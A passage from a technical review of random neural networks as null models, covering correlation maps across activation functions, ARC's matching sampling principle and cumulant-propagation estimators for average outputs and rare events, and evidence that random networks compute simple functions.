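The bracket is less than 1 whenever |k| is less than 1, so every layer shrinks the correlation. As k approaches 0, the bracket approaches p₁, so each layer eventually multiplies the correlation by about p₁, which gives the theorem's exponential decay. The bound also covers negative correlations. Dunbar and Aaronson's argument for these needs a small correction, which doesn't change the conclusion. They say that a negative correlation rises until it is no longer negative, but with tanh it only approaches 0 from below.

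Straight lines that miss the origin, σ(z) = az + b with b not zero, need separate treatment because their g is also a straight line. Their mean is b, so they fail the condition, and applying g repeatedly takes every correlation to 1. A straight line through the origin has g(k) = k, so the correlation never changes, and the theorem therefore excludes it even though its mean is zero.

Excluding opposite pairs matters for tanh. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a tanh network without biases has an output on −x that is exactly the negative of its output on x, so the correlation between the two outputs stays at −1 at any depth. The set of all inputs made of −1s and +1s contains 2^(n−1) such pairs. The shifted ReLU introduced below doesn't have this symmetry, and one layer changes a correlation of −1 to −0.47.

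### ReLU

ReLU's average over a standard Gaussian is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it fails the condition. Its correlation map has a closed form, which Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, list together with its power series:

g(k) = [√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)] / π = 1/π + k/2 + k²/(2π) + k⁴/(24π) + …

Two inputs that differ in exactly half of their places start with k = 0, so their correlation after one layer is 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after two layers, 0.60 after three, 0.74 after five, 0.87 after ten and 0.95 after twenty. Two Gaussians with correlation k have opposite signs with probability arccos(k)/π, so after ten layers a given neuron's preactivations on the two inputs have opposite signs about 16% of the time, compared with 50% for a random function.

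The slope of g is (π − arccos k)/π, which equals 1 at k = 1, so the correlation approaches 1 slowly. For large t, the gap 1 − k after t layers is roughly 9π²/(2t²), or 44/t², so doubling the depth divides the gap by about four.

*Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* (Joudaki and Hofmann, 2024) gives the slope as 0.95 in its table of activation functions and concludes that the gap shrinks exponentially. The closed form shows that this entry is wrong. The error doesn't change the verdict on ReLU as a null model, because the correlation tends to 1 in either case.

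With this collapse, it would be unsurprising if a network's m tested outputs were never all negative at once. For m = 2, the chance of this approaches the 75% calculated earlier for constant functions.

Two other popular activation functions fail less completely. Joudaki and Hofmann calculate that correlations settle at 0.76 for GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and at 0.60 for ELU, which replaces ReLU's flat half with a curve that dips below zero. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, does worse than ReLU. The square of its mean is 85% of its mean square, and each layer shrinks the gap 1 − k to about 15% of its previous size.

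### tanh and the shifted ReLU

tanh has zero mean because its negative half mirrors its positive half. ReLU acquires zero mean if one subtracts its average, which gives σ(z) = ReLU(z) − 1/√(2π). The same subtraction works for any activation function. In an earlier draft, Dunbar and Aaronson, in *Wide Neural Networks at Initialization can be Random Functions*, had offered only tanh as an example, and the shifted ReLU makes clear that the mean is what matters, not the S shape.

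Two slopes of g determine how many layers such a network needs. Both follow from averages of the activation function and its derivative σ′:

slope at 0 = E[σ′(z)]² / E[σ(z)²], slope at 1 = E[σ′(z)²] / E[σ(z)²].

For tanh, numerical integration gives E[σ²] = 0.394, E[σ′] = 0.606 and E[σ′²] = 0.464. The slopes are therefore 0.606²/0.394 = 0.93 at 0 and 0.464/0.394 = 1.18 at 1, which agree with Joudaki and Hofmann's table.

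The shifted ReLU requires no numerical integration. Its derivative is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so E[σ′] and E[σ′²] are both 1/2. Subtracting the mean lowers the mean square from 1/2 to 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. The slopes are therefore 0.25/0.341 = 0.73 and 0.5/0.341 = 1.47.

The slope at 1 determines how fast similar inputs move apart, because each layer multiplies a small gap 1 − k by about this number. The slope at 0 determines how fast the correlation shrinks once it is small. The hardest case for n = 1,000 is two inputs that differ in a single place. Their correlation in the first layer is 0.998, and a neuron's preactivations on them have opposite signs only 2% of the time. Applying g repeatedly gives the following.

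| Activation | g(0) | Slope at 0 | Slope at 1 | Correlation tends to | First layer with correlation below 1/2 | First layer with correlation below 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.318 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | none | none |
| tanh | 0 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 0 | 43 | 131 |
| ReLU − 1/√(2π) | 0 | 0.73 | 1.47 | 0 | 20 | 43 |

In the tanh network, the gap grows from 0.002 by about 18% per layer, and the correlation falls below a half at layer 43. The correlation then shrinks by just under 7% per layer, rising to 7% as it gets small, and falls below 1/n after another 88 layers. With the shifted ReLU, it falls below 1/n in a third as many layers in total. With ordinary ReLU, the same two inputs become even more alike, and their correlation is 0.9994 at layer 131.

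The layer counts can be estimated without iterating. Growing a gap of 2/n to about 1 takes ln(n/2)/ln(slope at 1) layers, and shrinking a correlation of about 1 to 1/n takes ln(n)/ln(1/slope at 0) layers. For n = 1,000, the total is about 134 layers for tanh (38 + 96) and 39 for the shifted ReLU (16 + 22, which differs from 39 because of rounding). The exact counts, excluding the first layer, are 130 and 42. Both terms grow with the logarithm of n, so a tanh network needs only about 14 more layers each time its width doubles. This is why Dunbar and Aaronson make depth proportional to log n in their conjecture for tanh networks.

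Most pairs of inputs are much easier to separate. Two random inputs differ in about half of their places, and for n = 1,000 their correlation is typically around 0.03 in either direction. A tanh network reduces the size of that correlation to below 0.001 in about 48 layers, and the shifted ReLU does so in about 12. Pairs that differ in a single place still matter because each input has a thousand such neighbours, and a null model that treated neighbours as one draw would overstate how many independent chances a behaviour has to occur.

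A steeper activation function needs fewer layers. Dunbar and Aaronson plot the correlation map for tanh(4z) rather than tanh(z), because the curve for tanh(z) is so close to the diagonal that the effect is hard to see. The extreme case is a function that returns only the sign of its input, for which g(k) is (2/π)·arcsin k, with a slope of 0.64 at 0 and an infinite slope at 1.

### How exact the zero has to be

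Even a small violation of the condition matters. Suppose an activation function has a small mean, which contributes a share p₀ of its mean square, and otherwise behaves like tanh. Near 0 the correlation map is then roughly p₀ + 0.93k, and the fixed point is at about p₀/0.07. If p₀ is 0.001, the permanent correlation is 0.014, fourteen times as large as p₀. The shifted ReLU is less sensitive because its correlation map has a lower slope at 0, which magnifies p₀ only about fourfold.

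Biases also make a network's responses to different inputs more alike, because a neuron's bias is the same for every input. If biases supply a share b of each preactivation's variance, the correlation map becomes b + (1 − b)g(k). In a tanh network with b = 5%, correlations settle at just under a half. When b is 15% or more, the map's slope at 1 is at most 1, and every correlation climbs to 1, as in a ReLU network. Assuming there are no biases is therefore a real restriction, though many practical networks start training with all biases at zero.

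Normalisation works in the other direction. Layer normalisation, a common component of modern networks, subtracts the average of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Joudaki and Hofmann show that if this happens after the activation function, the correlation map becomes

(g(k) − g(0)) / (1 − g(0)).

For ReLU this is exactly the map of the shifted ReLU. A wide network with ordinary ReLU activations can therefore meet the zero-mean condition if normalisation comes after the activation function. If normalisation comes before it, the map is unchanged and correlations still rise to 1.

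Joudaki and Hofmann also cover residual connections, which carry part of a layer's input past the activation function. In their version, the correlation map becomes a weighted average of g(k) and k. The fixed points stay the same, but the correlation approaches them more slowly. If half the weight is on k, tanh's slopes become 0.97 and 1.09, and the estimate for n = 1,000 doubles to about 270 layers.

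### Where the tools come from

Almost every tool in the proof is older than the theorem. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that, as its width grows, a random network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended this to any number of layers in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). They took the layers to infinite width one at a time, starting with the first, so that each layer receives inputs that are already Gaussian. This gave them the covariance recursion above, in a form that allows biases and any weight variance. They note that the same recursion had already appeared in work on kernels (functions that measure how similar two inputs are) and on how signals travel through deep networks.

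In the work on kernels, Daniely and colleagues wrote the correlation map, which they call the "dual activation", as a power series with squared Hermite coefficients. They also proved that the kernel of a fully connected network with any nonlinear activation becomes degenerate when the number of layers is very large, so it no longer carries useful information about which inputs are similar.

Poole and colleagues developed a theory of how two quantities change from layer to layer, the size of one input's preactivations and the correlation between two inputs. They checked it against simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, where the sizes settled within about 4 layers and the correlations in about 20. The function that maps the correlation in one layer to the correlation in the next has a slope at 1 that gives the factor by which a layer stretches a small difference between inputs.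 Poole and colleagues used this slope to divide networks into an ordered phase, where it is below 1 and nearby inputs merge, and a chaotic phase, where it is above 1 and they separate. By this criterion, Dunbar and Aaronson's tanh networks are chaotic, with a slope of 1.18, and ReLU networks are on the boundary, with a slope of exactly 1.

Poole and colleagues found the fixed points by solving the equations numerically for particular networks. Two later papers proved general results, and Dunbar and Aaronson, who wrote after both, cite neither. In *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023) proved that when networks centre and normalise their activations, the correlations between different inputs shrink to zero exponentially with depth. A year later, Joudaki and Hofmann proved that every nonlinear activation function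 has exactly one attracting fixed point, which is never negative and is 0 when the activation has zero mean. They also proved that, with zero mean, each layer multiplies |k|/(1 − |k|) by at most 1/(2 − p₁). For the pair of inputs that differ in one place, this guarantees that a tanh network brings the correlation below 1/1,000 within 196 further layers, though it actually takes 130.

The zero-mean condition was already in the literature for infinitely wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson extend the analysis to finite ones by combining the fixed-point argument with an expansion in powers of 1/n from a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. They conclude that if the width is large enough for the depth, the joint distribution of the outputs on a fixed set of inputs is exponentially close to that of independent Gaussians. They expect the required width to grow exponentially with depth for most activation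 functions.

Joudaki and Hofmann describe a deep network as losing information about how similar its inputs were, and they suggest limiting depth or nonlinearity so that enough of this information survives for training. Dunbar and Aaronson instead need a network that loses as much of it as possible, because only such a network has outputs on 2^n inputs that come close to 2^n independent draws. Their best null model is therefore a random network that is deeper, or more strongly nonlinear, than Joudaki and Hofmann's advice would favour for training.

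## The case for estimating behaviour instead of verifying it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since used random networks in another way, by trying to predict a network's average output over random inputs using its weights. The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. ARC wants a method that is at least as accurate and takes no more computing time.

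Verification gives a yes or no answer about one improbable property, but developers often need a number, such as the probability that a model does something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple safety scheme in which a second program labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0), and developers train the model to lower the average label. Sampling cannot measure that average if catastrophes are rare, since an event with probability 10^−18 occurs about once in 10^18 runs. But if the label is 1 exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, then about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and their product, 10^−18, is the average label.

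### The matching sampling principle

If a network's outputs have variance V over random inputs, the average of N runs has an expected squared error of V/N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so the error is ε²V. Its matching sampling principle claims that every network architecture has an estimator that does as well. For any setting of the weights, there is an advice string, at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights, with which the estimator

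- takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network,
- has a squared error of at most ε²V,
- and is mechanistic.

This has to hold for every ε above zero. Without a further condition, the advice string could just contain the average. To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and ARC averages its error over c. A short string cannot contain the answers for every context.

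Sampling meets the first two requirements, so the principle would be trivial without the third. That requirement depends on the word "mechanistic", which ARC says it cannot define formally.

The requirement on the advice string is also weaker than in the no-coincidence conjecture, which needs advice of a kind that almost no random circuit has. Here the estimator can accept the advice without verifying it. Random networks need no advice, because ARC treats the weights as the context c, which leaves no other parameters to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that random networks are the natural starting point because they are the simplest and because every network is random before training. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step.

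### What "mechanistic" means

Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives a working definition, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour you have seen. His example is estimating the fraction of whole numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. This is equivalent to estimating the average score when each of those numbers scores +1 and every other number scores −1.

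Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results provide no information about the other billion numbers, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them. The mechanistic estimate is better here because number theorists have proved that the average tends to zero.

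The rule can also give absurd answers. Suppose a network with n input bits outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, and nothing in its known structure explains why. A mechanistic estimator that started from an average of 0 should then answer 100/2^n, while sampling would give the obvious answer, 1. ARC replies that a network that always outputs 1 must do so for a reason, and that the advice string can supply that reason. The principle rests on the same belief as the no-coincidence conjecture.

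Some facts have no reason behind them, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits uses only the first ten, and happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The advice can identify the ten bits, but the estimator still has to run the circuit to find the 49%. With time for only 512 runs, it can check half the settings and assume that the rest split evenly. If the 1,024 outputs are like coin flips, the expected squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for sampling. This fourfold reduction is useful, but much smaller than the gain from knowing that three rare conditions are independent.

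In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. But he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The difficulty matters because an advice string is useless if nobody can find it. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

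### Random half-spaces

ARC first tried the idea on a problem with no hidden layers. Given k random unit vectors v₁, …, vₖ in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the fraction of directions x that have a positive dot product with all k. The vectors are the rows of a one-layer network's weight matrix, so the fraction measures how often all k outputs are positive. This is similar to the earlier example of all-negative outputs, with the signs reversed.

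If the k conditions were independent, the probability that all k hold would be 2^−k. For two vectors with dot product ρ, the exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), so vectors with ρ = 0.1 give 26.5942% instead of 25%. For four or more vectors, there is no simple general formula.

ARC approximates the conditions with polynomials. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x is on the positive side of vₜ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with the constant polynomial 1. For each vector vₜ in turn, it multiplies the current polynomial by hₜ and replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree d or less. The estimate is the exact average of the last polynomial.

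With d = 1 and two vectors, this is easy to do by hand. For a Gaussian x, the closest straight-line fit to h₁ is 1/2 + (v₁·x)/√(2π). Multiplying it by h₂ and averaging gives 1/4 + ρ/(2π), which is 26.5915% for ρ = 0.1. The error is 0.0027 percentage points, and the calculation used no samples.

ARC chooses d as the largest whole number with n^d at most 1/ε². A polynomial of degree d in n variables has on the order of n^d coefficients, so the algorithm tracks about as many numbers as sampling would draw samples. The same approach works for the proportion of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and for the permanent of a random matrix of −1s and +1s (the permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but adds every term instead of subtracting some). ARC has no general solution for vectors drawn from a Gaussian with arbitrary covariances, or for vectors that a learning algorithm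 has chosen.

### Cumulants

Wu and colleagues deal with hidden layers by cumulant propagation, a method that Christiano, Neyman and Xu had introduced in 2022. A Gaussian input produces a complicated distribution of activations at each layer, and cumulants are a way of summarising such a distribution. The first-order cumulants κ(X) are the means, and the second-order cumulants κ(X, Y) are the covariances. The third-order cumulants are

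κ(X, Y, Z) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])].

From the fourth order on, the definition also subtracts what the lower orders already account for. Let X and Y be independent fair coin flips worth −1 or +1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so each pair has zero covariance, but κ(X, Y, Z) = 1 because the three are dependent when taken together.

In a wide network, each preactivation is a sum of many small terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so the preactivation's higher cumulants are small. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants up to some order K and ignores most of the rest.

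Weight matrices cause no error. If zᵢ = Σₐ Wᵢₐxₐ, then

κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σₐ Σ_b Wᵢₐ Wⱼ_b κ(xₐ, x_b),

and higher orders work the same way, with one weight for each index.

Activation functions need an approximation. If zᵢ and zⱼ are jointly Gaussian with covariance s, the covariance of their activations is

c₁(i)c₁(j)·s + c₂(i)c₂(j)·s²/2 + c₃(i)c₃(j)·s³/6 + …

The coefficients depend on the activation function and on each preactivation's mean and variance, and c₁ is the activation function's average slope. The correlation map uses the same Hermite expansion, but for one neuron with random weights on two inputs rather than two neurons with fixed weights on one random input. When the preactivations are not quite Gaussian, the expansion has further terms that depend on their higher cumulants.

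For two different neurons, the covariance s is typically about 1/√n, so the terms of the series shrink quickly. For ReLU with variances of 1, and s = 1/16, which is typical for n = 256, the first term is 0.0156 and the second adds only 2%. But if i and j are the same neuron, s is that neuron's variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The first term is then 0.25, whereas the true variance of the activation is 0.341. Keeping only the first term would make the variance of every activation 27% too small at any width.

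Cumulants of any order have this problem when an index repeats. Wu and colleagues avoid it by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For a variance, they calculate E[σ(z)²] − E[σ(z)]² directly. When K is odd, they also track one number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the total variance of the layer. In their experiments, the error stopped falling with width when they removed both corrections.

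### One ReLU layer by hand

The simplest version, K = 1, tracks the mean of every neuron and one variance that all neurons in a layer share. Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs and two neurons with preactivations

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 1.2x₁ − 1.6x₂.

Both preactivations have mean 0. Their variances are the sums of the squared weights, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and 1.44 + 2.56 = 4, so their standard deviations are 1 and 2. ReLU turns a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s into an activation with mean 0.399s and variance 0.341s². The two activations therefore have means 0.399 and 0.798, and variances 0.341 and 1.363.

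Now let the output be y = 1.5·ReLU(z₁) − 0.5·ReLU(z₂). Its average is 1.5 × 0.399 − 0.5 × 0.798 = 0.199. This is exact because the first-layer preactivations are Gaussian.

The algorithm starts approximating if y goes through a second ReLU. With K = 1, it replaces the two variances with their average, 0.852, and treats the activations as uncorrelated. This makes the variance of y 0.852 × (1.5² + 0.5²) = 2.13. If y were Gaussian with mean 0.199 and variance 2.13, the average of ReLU(y) would be 0.687, but the true value is 0.503.

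With K = 2, the estimate keeps the two variances separate and includes the covariance. The covariance of z₁ and z₂ is 0.72 − 1.28 = −0.56. ReLU's average slope is 1/2 for both, so the estimated covariance of the activations is −0.56/4 = −0.14, compared with an exact value of −0.127. The estimated variance of y falls to 1.32 and the estimate for ReLU(y) falls to 0.565, which cuts the error to a third. Most of the remaining error comes from treating y as Gaussian, which is a poor approximation for a sum of two terms but a much better one for a sum of 256.

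According to Wu and colleagues' operation counts, K = 1 takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs, and K = 2 takes as much as running it on about 3.5n inputs, or roughly 900 for n = 256.

### What Wu and colleagues proved

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of order ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so its cost grows as n²/ε². For networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove two results:

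- Basic cumulant propagation achieves an error of order ε² in time n²/ε², the same as sampling.
- A factorised version needs only n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n².

In both cases ε may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/n^K. It takes about n^(K+1) operations, because a table of order-K cumulants has n^K entries and multiplying it by one weight matrix takes n operations per entry. Sampling needs n^K runs of n^2 operations each for the same error, or n^(K+2) operations in total. Tracking cumulants therefore takes fewer operations by a factor of n when the target error is about 1/n^K for some whole number K. If K = 2 just misses the target, K = 3 is needed, and the advantage can disappear.

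The factorised version stores the largest table in a compressed form of size n^(K−1), which saves another factor of n and makes it more efficient than sampling even in the worst case. The compression works only when K ≥ 3, which is why the theorem has a condition on ε. At lower accuracy, the theorem guarantees only that the method is as efficient as sampling.

The error in these theorems is averaged over random networks, so the algorithm could still be badly wrong about a particular network. If a network's true average is many standard deviations from the estimate, Winer counts this as one of the coincidences that need a structural reason. Random networks are again the null model, here for the size of the estimator's error.

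ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover it. Wu and colleagues believe the proofs extend to most activation functions, but the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

### Cheaper than sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues compared each estimate with the average of 2^34 samples, about 17 billion, and counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring time. They also divided the squared error by the variance of the output, so that an estimate from N samples scores exactly 1/N.

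At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised algorithms were around 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, they were mostly 10 to 100 times better, and in places more than 100 times better. The best algorithms beat sampling over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its sample points more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about ten. With eight hidden layers, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling at K = 4.

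Once the networks were wide enough, the error fell with width as 1/n^K, as predicted. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse.

These savings are in the number of operations. The algorithms were still faster than sampling in running time for networks with two hidden layers, but ARC says they are often slower because it did not seriously try to optimise the code. Most of the running time goes on a small share of the operations, which the program carries out inefficiently. Better code should therefore narrow the gap, though nobody has yet shown by how much.

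### Rare events

The matching sampling principle by itself guarantees very little about rare events. If a rare event has probability p, its variance is about p, so sampling with N runs has a squared error of about p/N. Guessing zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. An estimator could therefore meet the accuracy requirement while ignoring every event too rare to sample. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point with a combination lock, where guessing that it never opens is extremely accurate in absolute terms.

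Wu and colleagues therefore tested rare events separately and measured the error relative to the probability. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the probability of exceeding 3. They ran the factorised algorithm with K = 3, which used about as many operations as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700.

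For probabilities a hundred times lower, around 2 in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. The relative error of sampling would be about 1,000%, because it nearly always returns zero and otherwise returns a figure at least a hundred times too high. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times below the sampling limit. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

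Two of the alternatives used samples to estimate the shape of the distribution and then extrapolated into its tail. One fitted a Gaussian, and the other did better by also estimating the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Calculating that cumulant from the weights did better still. These results are more directly relevant to ARC's purpose than the savings on ordinary averages, although exceeding 3 in a random network is a much simpler event than a catastrophe in a trained one.

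### Why correlated outputs do no harm

All these experiments used ordinary ReLU, an activation function that Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem does not cover. In such networks, outputs on different inputs are strongly correlated when the weights are redrawn and the inputs stay fixed. Wu and colleagues instead fix the weights and give them to the algorithm, which can then use any effect the weights have in common across inputs. The algorithm requires different neurons to be only weakly related on a random input, and great width ensures this whether or not the activation function has zero mean.

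The correlation makes the problem worth solving. Random inputs to a wide ReLU network start out almost uncorrelated. Their correlation after a given number of layers equals the share of the output's mean square that comes from each network's own average output rather than from variation between inputs. That share is 32% after one layer and 87% after ten. If a wide network's activation function had zero mean, the average output would be close to zero in almost every network, and guessing zero would be hard to improve on.

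Without biases, the average for tanh is exactly zero by symmetry, so Wu and colleagues had to add biases to test tanh. They chose the weight and bias variances so that the correlation map has a slope of exactly 1 at k = 1. Correlations therefore rise to 1, as they do with ReLU, so the tanh networks are also far from random functions. The results for tanh and GELU resembled those for ReLU.

Neither function has simple formulas for all the averages the algorithm needs, so Wu and colleagues calculated them numerically by evaluating each function at 100 chosen points. They concede that this step is arguably not mechanistic, because it infers an average from a finite set of values.

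### Depth

Relative to the variance of the output, the error of cumulant propagation depends on depth, while sampling's doesn't. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation, for L hidden layers of width n, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements at width 256 roughly fit this. With K = 3, doubling the depth multiplies this limit by eight, and the network has to be twice as wide to compensate. ReLU's collapse also makes sampling easier in deep networks, because the output varies less from one input to another as depth increases.

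The theorems assume a fixed number of hidden layers, so they don't cover Dunbar and Aaronson's networks, whose depth grows with log n. If the conjectured bound applies to those networks, it would still shrink as width increases. The bound need not shrink when depth grows in proportion to width. Matching sampling in that case is an open problem, as it is for narrow networks when the required accuracy keeps increasing. Wu and colleagues also leave open what happens when weights are not Gaussian or not independent. ARC expects recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder, because reusing weights gives structure more chances to arise.

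In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of the average output of random ReLU networks. The networks in the warm-up round had eight hidden layers of width 256. Contestants may use any method, but ARC strongly expects the best ones to be mechanistic.

Two contestants' accounts from August give that expectation little support so far. In the first main round, the networks had width 256 and 32 layers, and the budget allowed about 65,000 runs. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant under the pseudonym skibidi toilet (2026), uses the fact that doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. The average over Gaussian inputs is therefore a known constant times the average over a sphere, which the contestant estimated with a cubature rule, a weighted average over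 chosen points. This method treats the chosen inputs as representative of all the others, which a mechanistic method is not allowed to do.

The next round used networks with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers. In *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), another contestant combined three parts covariance propagation with one part Monte Carlo sampling and reported a result about 25% below the baseline on 100 public test networks.

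## The case that random networks are too simple to serve as a baseline

Several papers have found that most random networks compute simple functions. If so, a random network's behaviour has a lot of structure before any training, and a random network is a quite different baseline from a random function.

The sign of a network's output can be treated as a yes-or-no answer. If a random ReLU network has two wide hidden layers and takes inputs made of 1,000 values, each −1 or +1, it gives the same answer to an input and to all of a hundred others that each differ from it in one value about 87% of the time. For a random function, the probability is 2^−100, or about 10^−30.

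This invalidates the estimate exp(−pN), which assumes independent outputs. It also makes a behaviour that random networks share look like chance even when the architecture produces it, so anyone who relies on the baseline will conclude that there is nothing to explain.

### How many bits change the answer

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) asked how much of an input has to change before a network's answer changes. They studied yes-or-no networks like the one above, with Gaussian weights, in the limit of infinite width.

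For a random function, about half of an input's neighbours have the other answer, so the nearest input with a different answer is one bit flip away. Flipping bits at random changes the answer after two flips on average. For a random ReLU network with n-bit inputs, De Palma and colleagues prove that the nearest input with a different answer is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, and that the number of random flips needed to change the answer grows in proportion to n. In their simulations, that number is about n/3. For n = 1,000, changing the answer therefore takes on average at least about 5 well-chosen flips, or about 330 random ones.

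This follows from the correlation map. Flipping one bit lowers the correlation between two inputs from 1 to 1 − 2/n. ReLU's map has a slope of 1 where the correlation is 1, so after a few layers the correlation between the outputs is still about 1 − 2/n. If we scale the output to have variance 1, one flip changes it by a Gaussian amount with variance 4/n, which is typically a change of about 0.06 for n = 1,000. If successive changes were independent, it would take about n/4 random flips to change the output by as much as its typical size. Flipping the most effective bits takes far fewer, because the largest of n Gaussian draws is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size.

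The 87% has the same source. A hundred single flips move the output towards zero by at most about 0.16, and the output starts within 0.16 of zero only 13% of the time.

The simulations used 1,000 random networks of each size, with two hidden layers of n neurons, weights of variance 2/n and no biases. The measured distance to the nearest different answer matched the formula's constant to within 1.5%. However, answers are more stable for some inputs than for others. In an exhaustive search, a single flip could change the answer for 38% of inputs at n = 100 and 29% at n = 150.

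"Simple" here means insensitive to small changes in the input, which is narrower than having a short description. The parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd, takes one line to describe, but flipping any bit changes its answer. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a random ReLU network computes parity with exponentially small probability.

### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is off and passes its input through unchanged when it is on. As long as no neuron switches state, the whole network is linear, so the function it computes is made up of linear pieces, one for each pattern of on and off neurons that some input produces. In the networks with the most pieces, the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

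Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that typical networks come nowhere near this. For random weights and biases, the average number of pieces per unit volume of input space is at most

(T · number of neurons)^d / d!

where d is the number of inputs and T depends on the sizes of the network's gradients and biases. Depth does not appear in the formula. The argument is easiest to follow along a straight line through input space. A neuron switches state when its preactivation crosses a threshold that its bias sets. To switch many times, the preactivation has to swing back and forth across that particular level, which takes either very steep slopes or a carefully placed bias. Random weights of variance 2/n make both unlikely, and they give neurons in late layers the same average steepness as neurons in early ones.

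A network with three layers of 32 neurons could in principle have 2^96 (about 10^29) activation patterns, since each of its 96 neurons can be on or off. Hanin and Rolnick expected only about 96 linear pieces along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane, and they counted roughly that many in random networks. Even after they trained such networks to memorise random labels, the counts stayed within a small factor of their starting values.

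These results are for one or two input dimensions, or for thin slices of a larger space. The formula is much less restrictive when the number of inputs equals the width, as it does in Dunbar and Aaronson's networks. If we leave out T, the formula allows a network with n inputs and ℓ layers of n neurons to have about (eℓ)^n pieces, and there are only 2^n inputs made of −1s and +1s. Each of those inputs could have its own piece, so the bound cannot show that the outputs on them are related.

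### Simplicity across architectures

Whether the bias extends beyond ReLU is mainly an empirical question. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and biases and evaluated each one on a grid of points in a square to produce a greyscale picture. Their three measures of a picture's complexity agreed closely: the frequencies of the waves that add up to it, the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how well a standard compression algorithm shrinks it.

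The complexity of the pictures depended on the activation function but not on the network's width. ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight scale, with almost no variation from one network to the next. Pictures from networks with GELU and similar activations were also simple, though a little less so when the networks were deep or the weights were large. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight scale.

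Weight scale matters for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases multiplies the output by a constant and leaves the shape of the function unchanged. In a tanh network, small weights keep the preactivations near zero, where tanh is almost straight, so the network is nearly linear. Larger weights push the preactivations into the curved parts of tanh, which makes the function more complex. Teney and colleagues' default weights have variance 1/n in a network of constant width. Dunbar and Aaronson's rule gives tanh networks a variance of about 2.5/n, well towards the complex end of the range. The two settings are not directly comparable because Teney and colleagues also used random biases, which have the opposite effect to larger weights.

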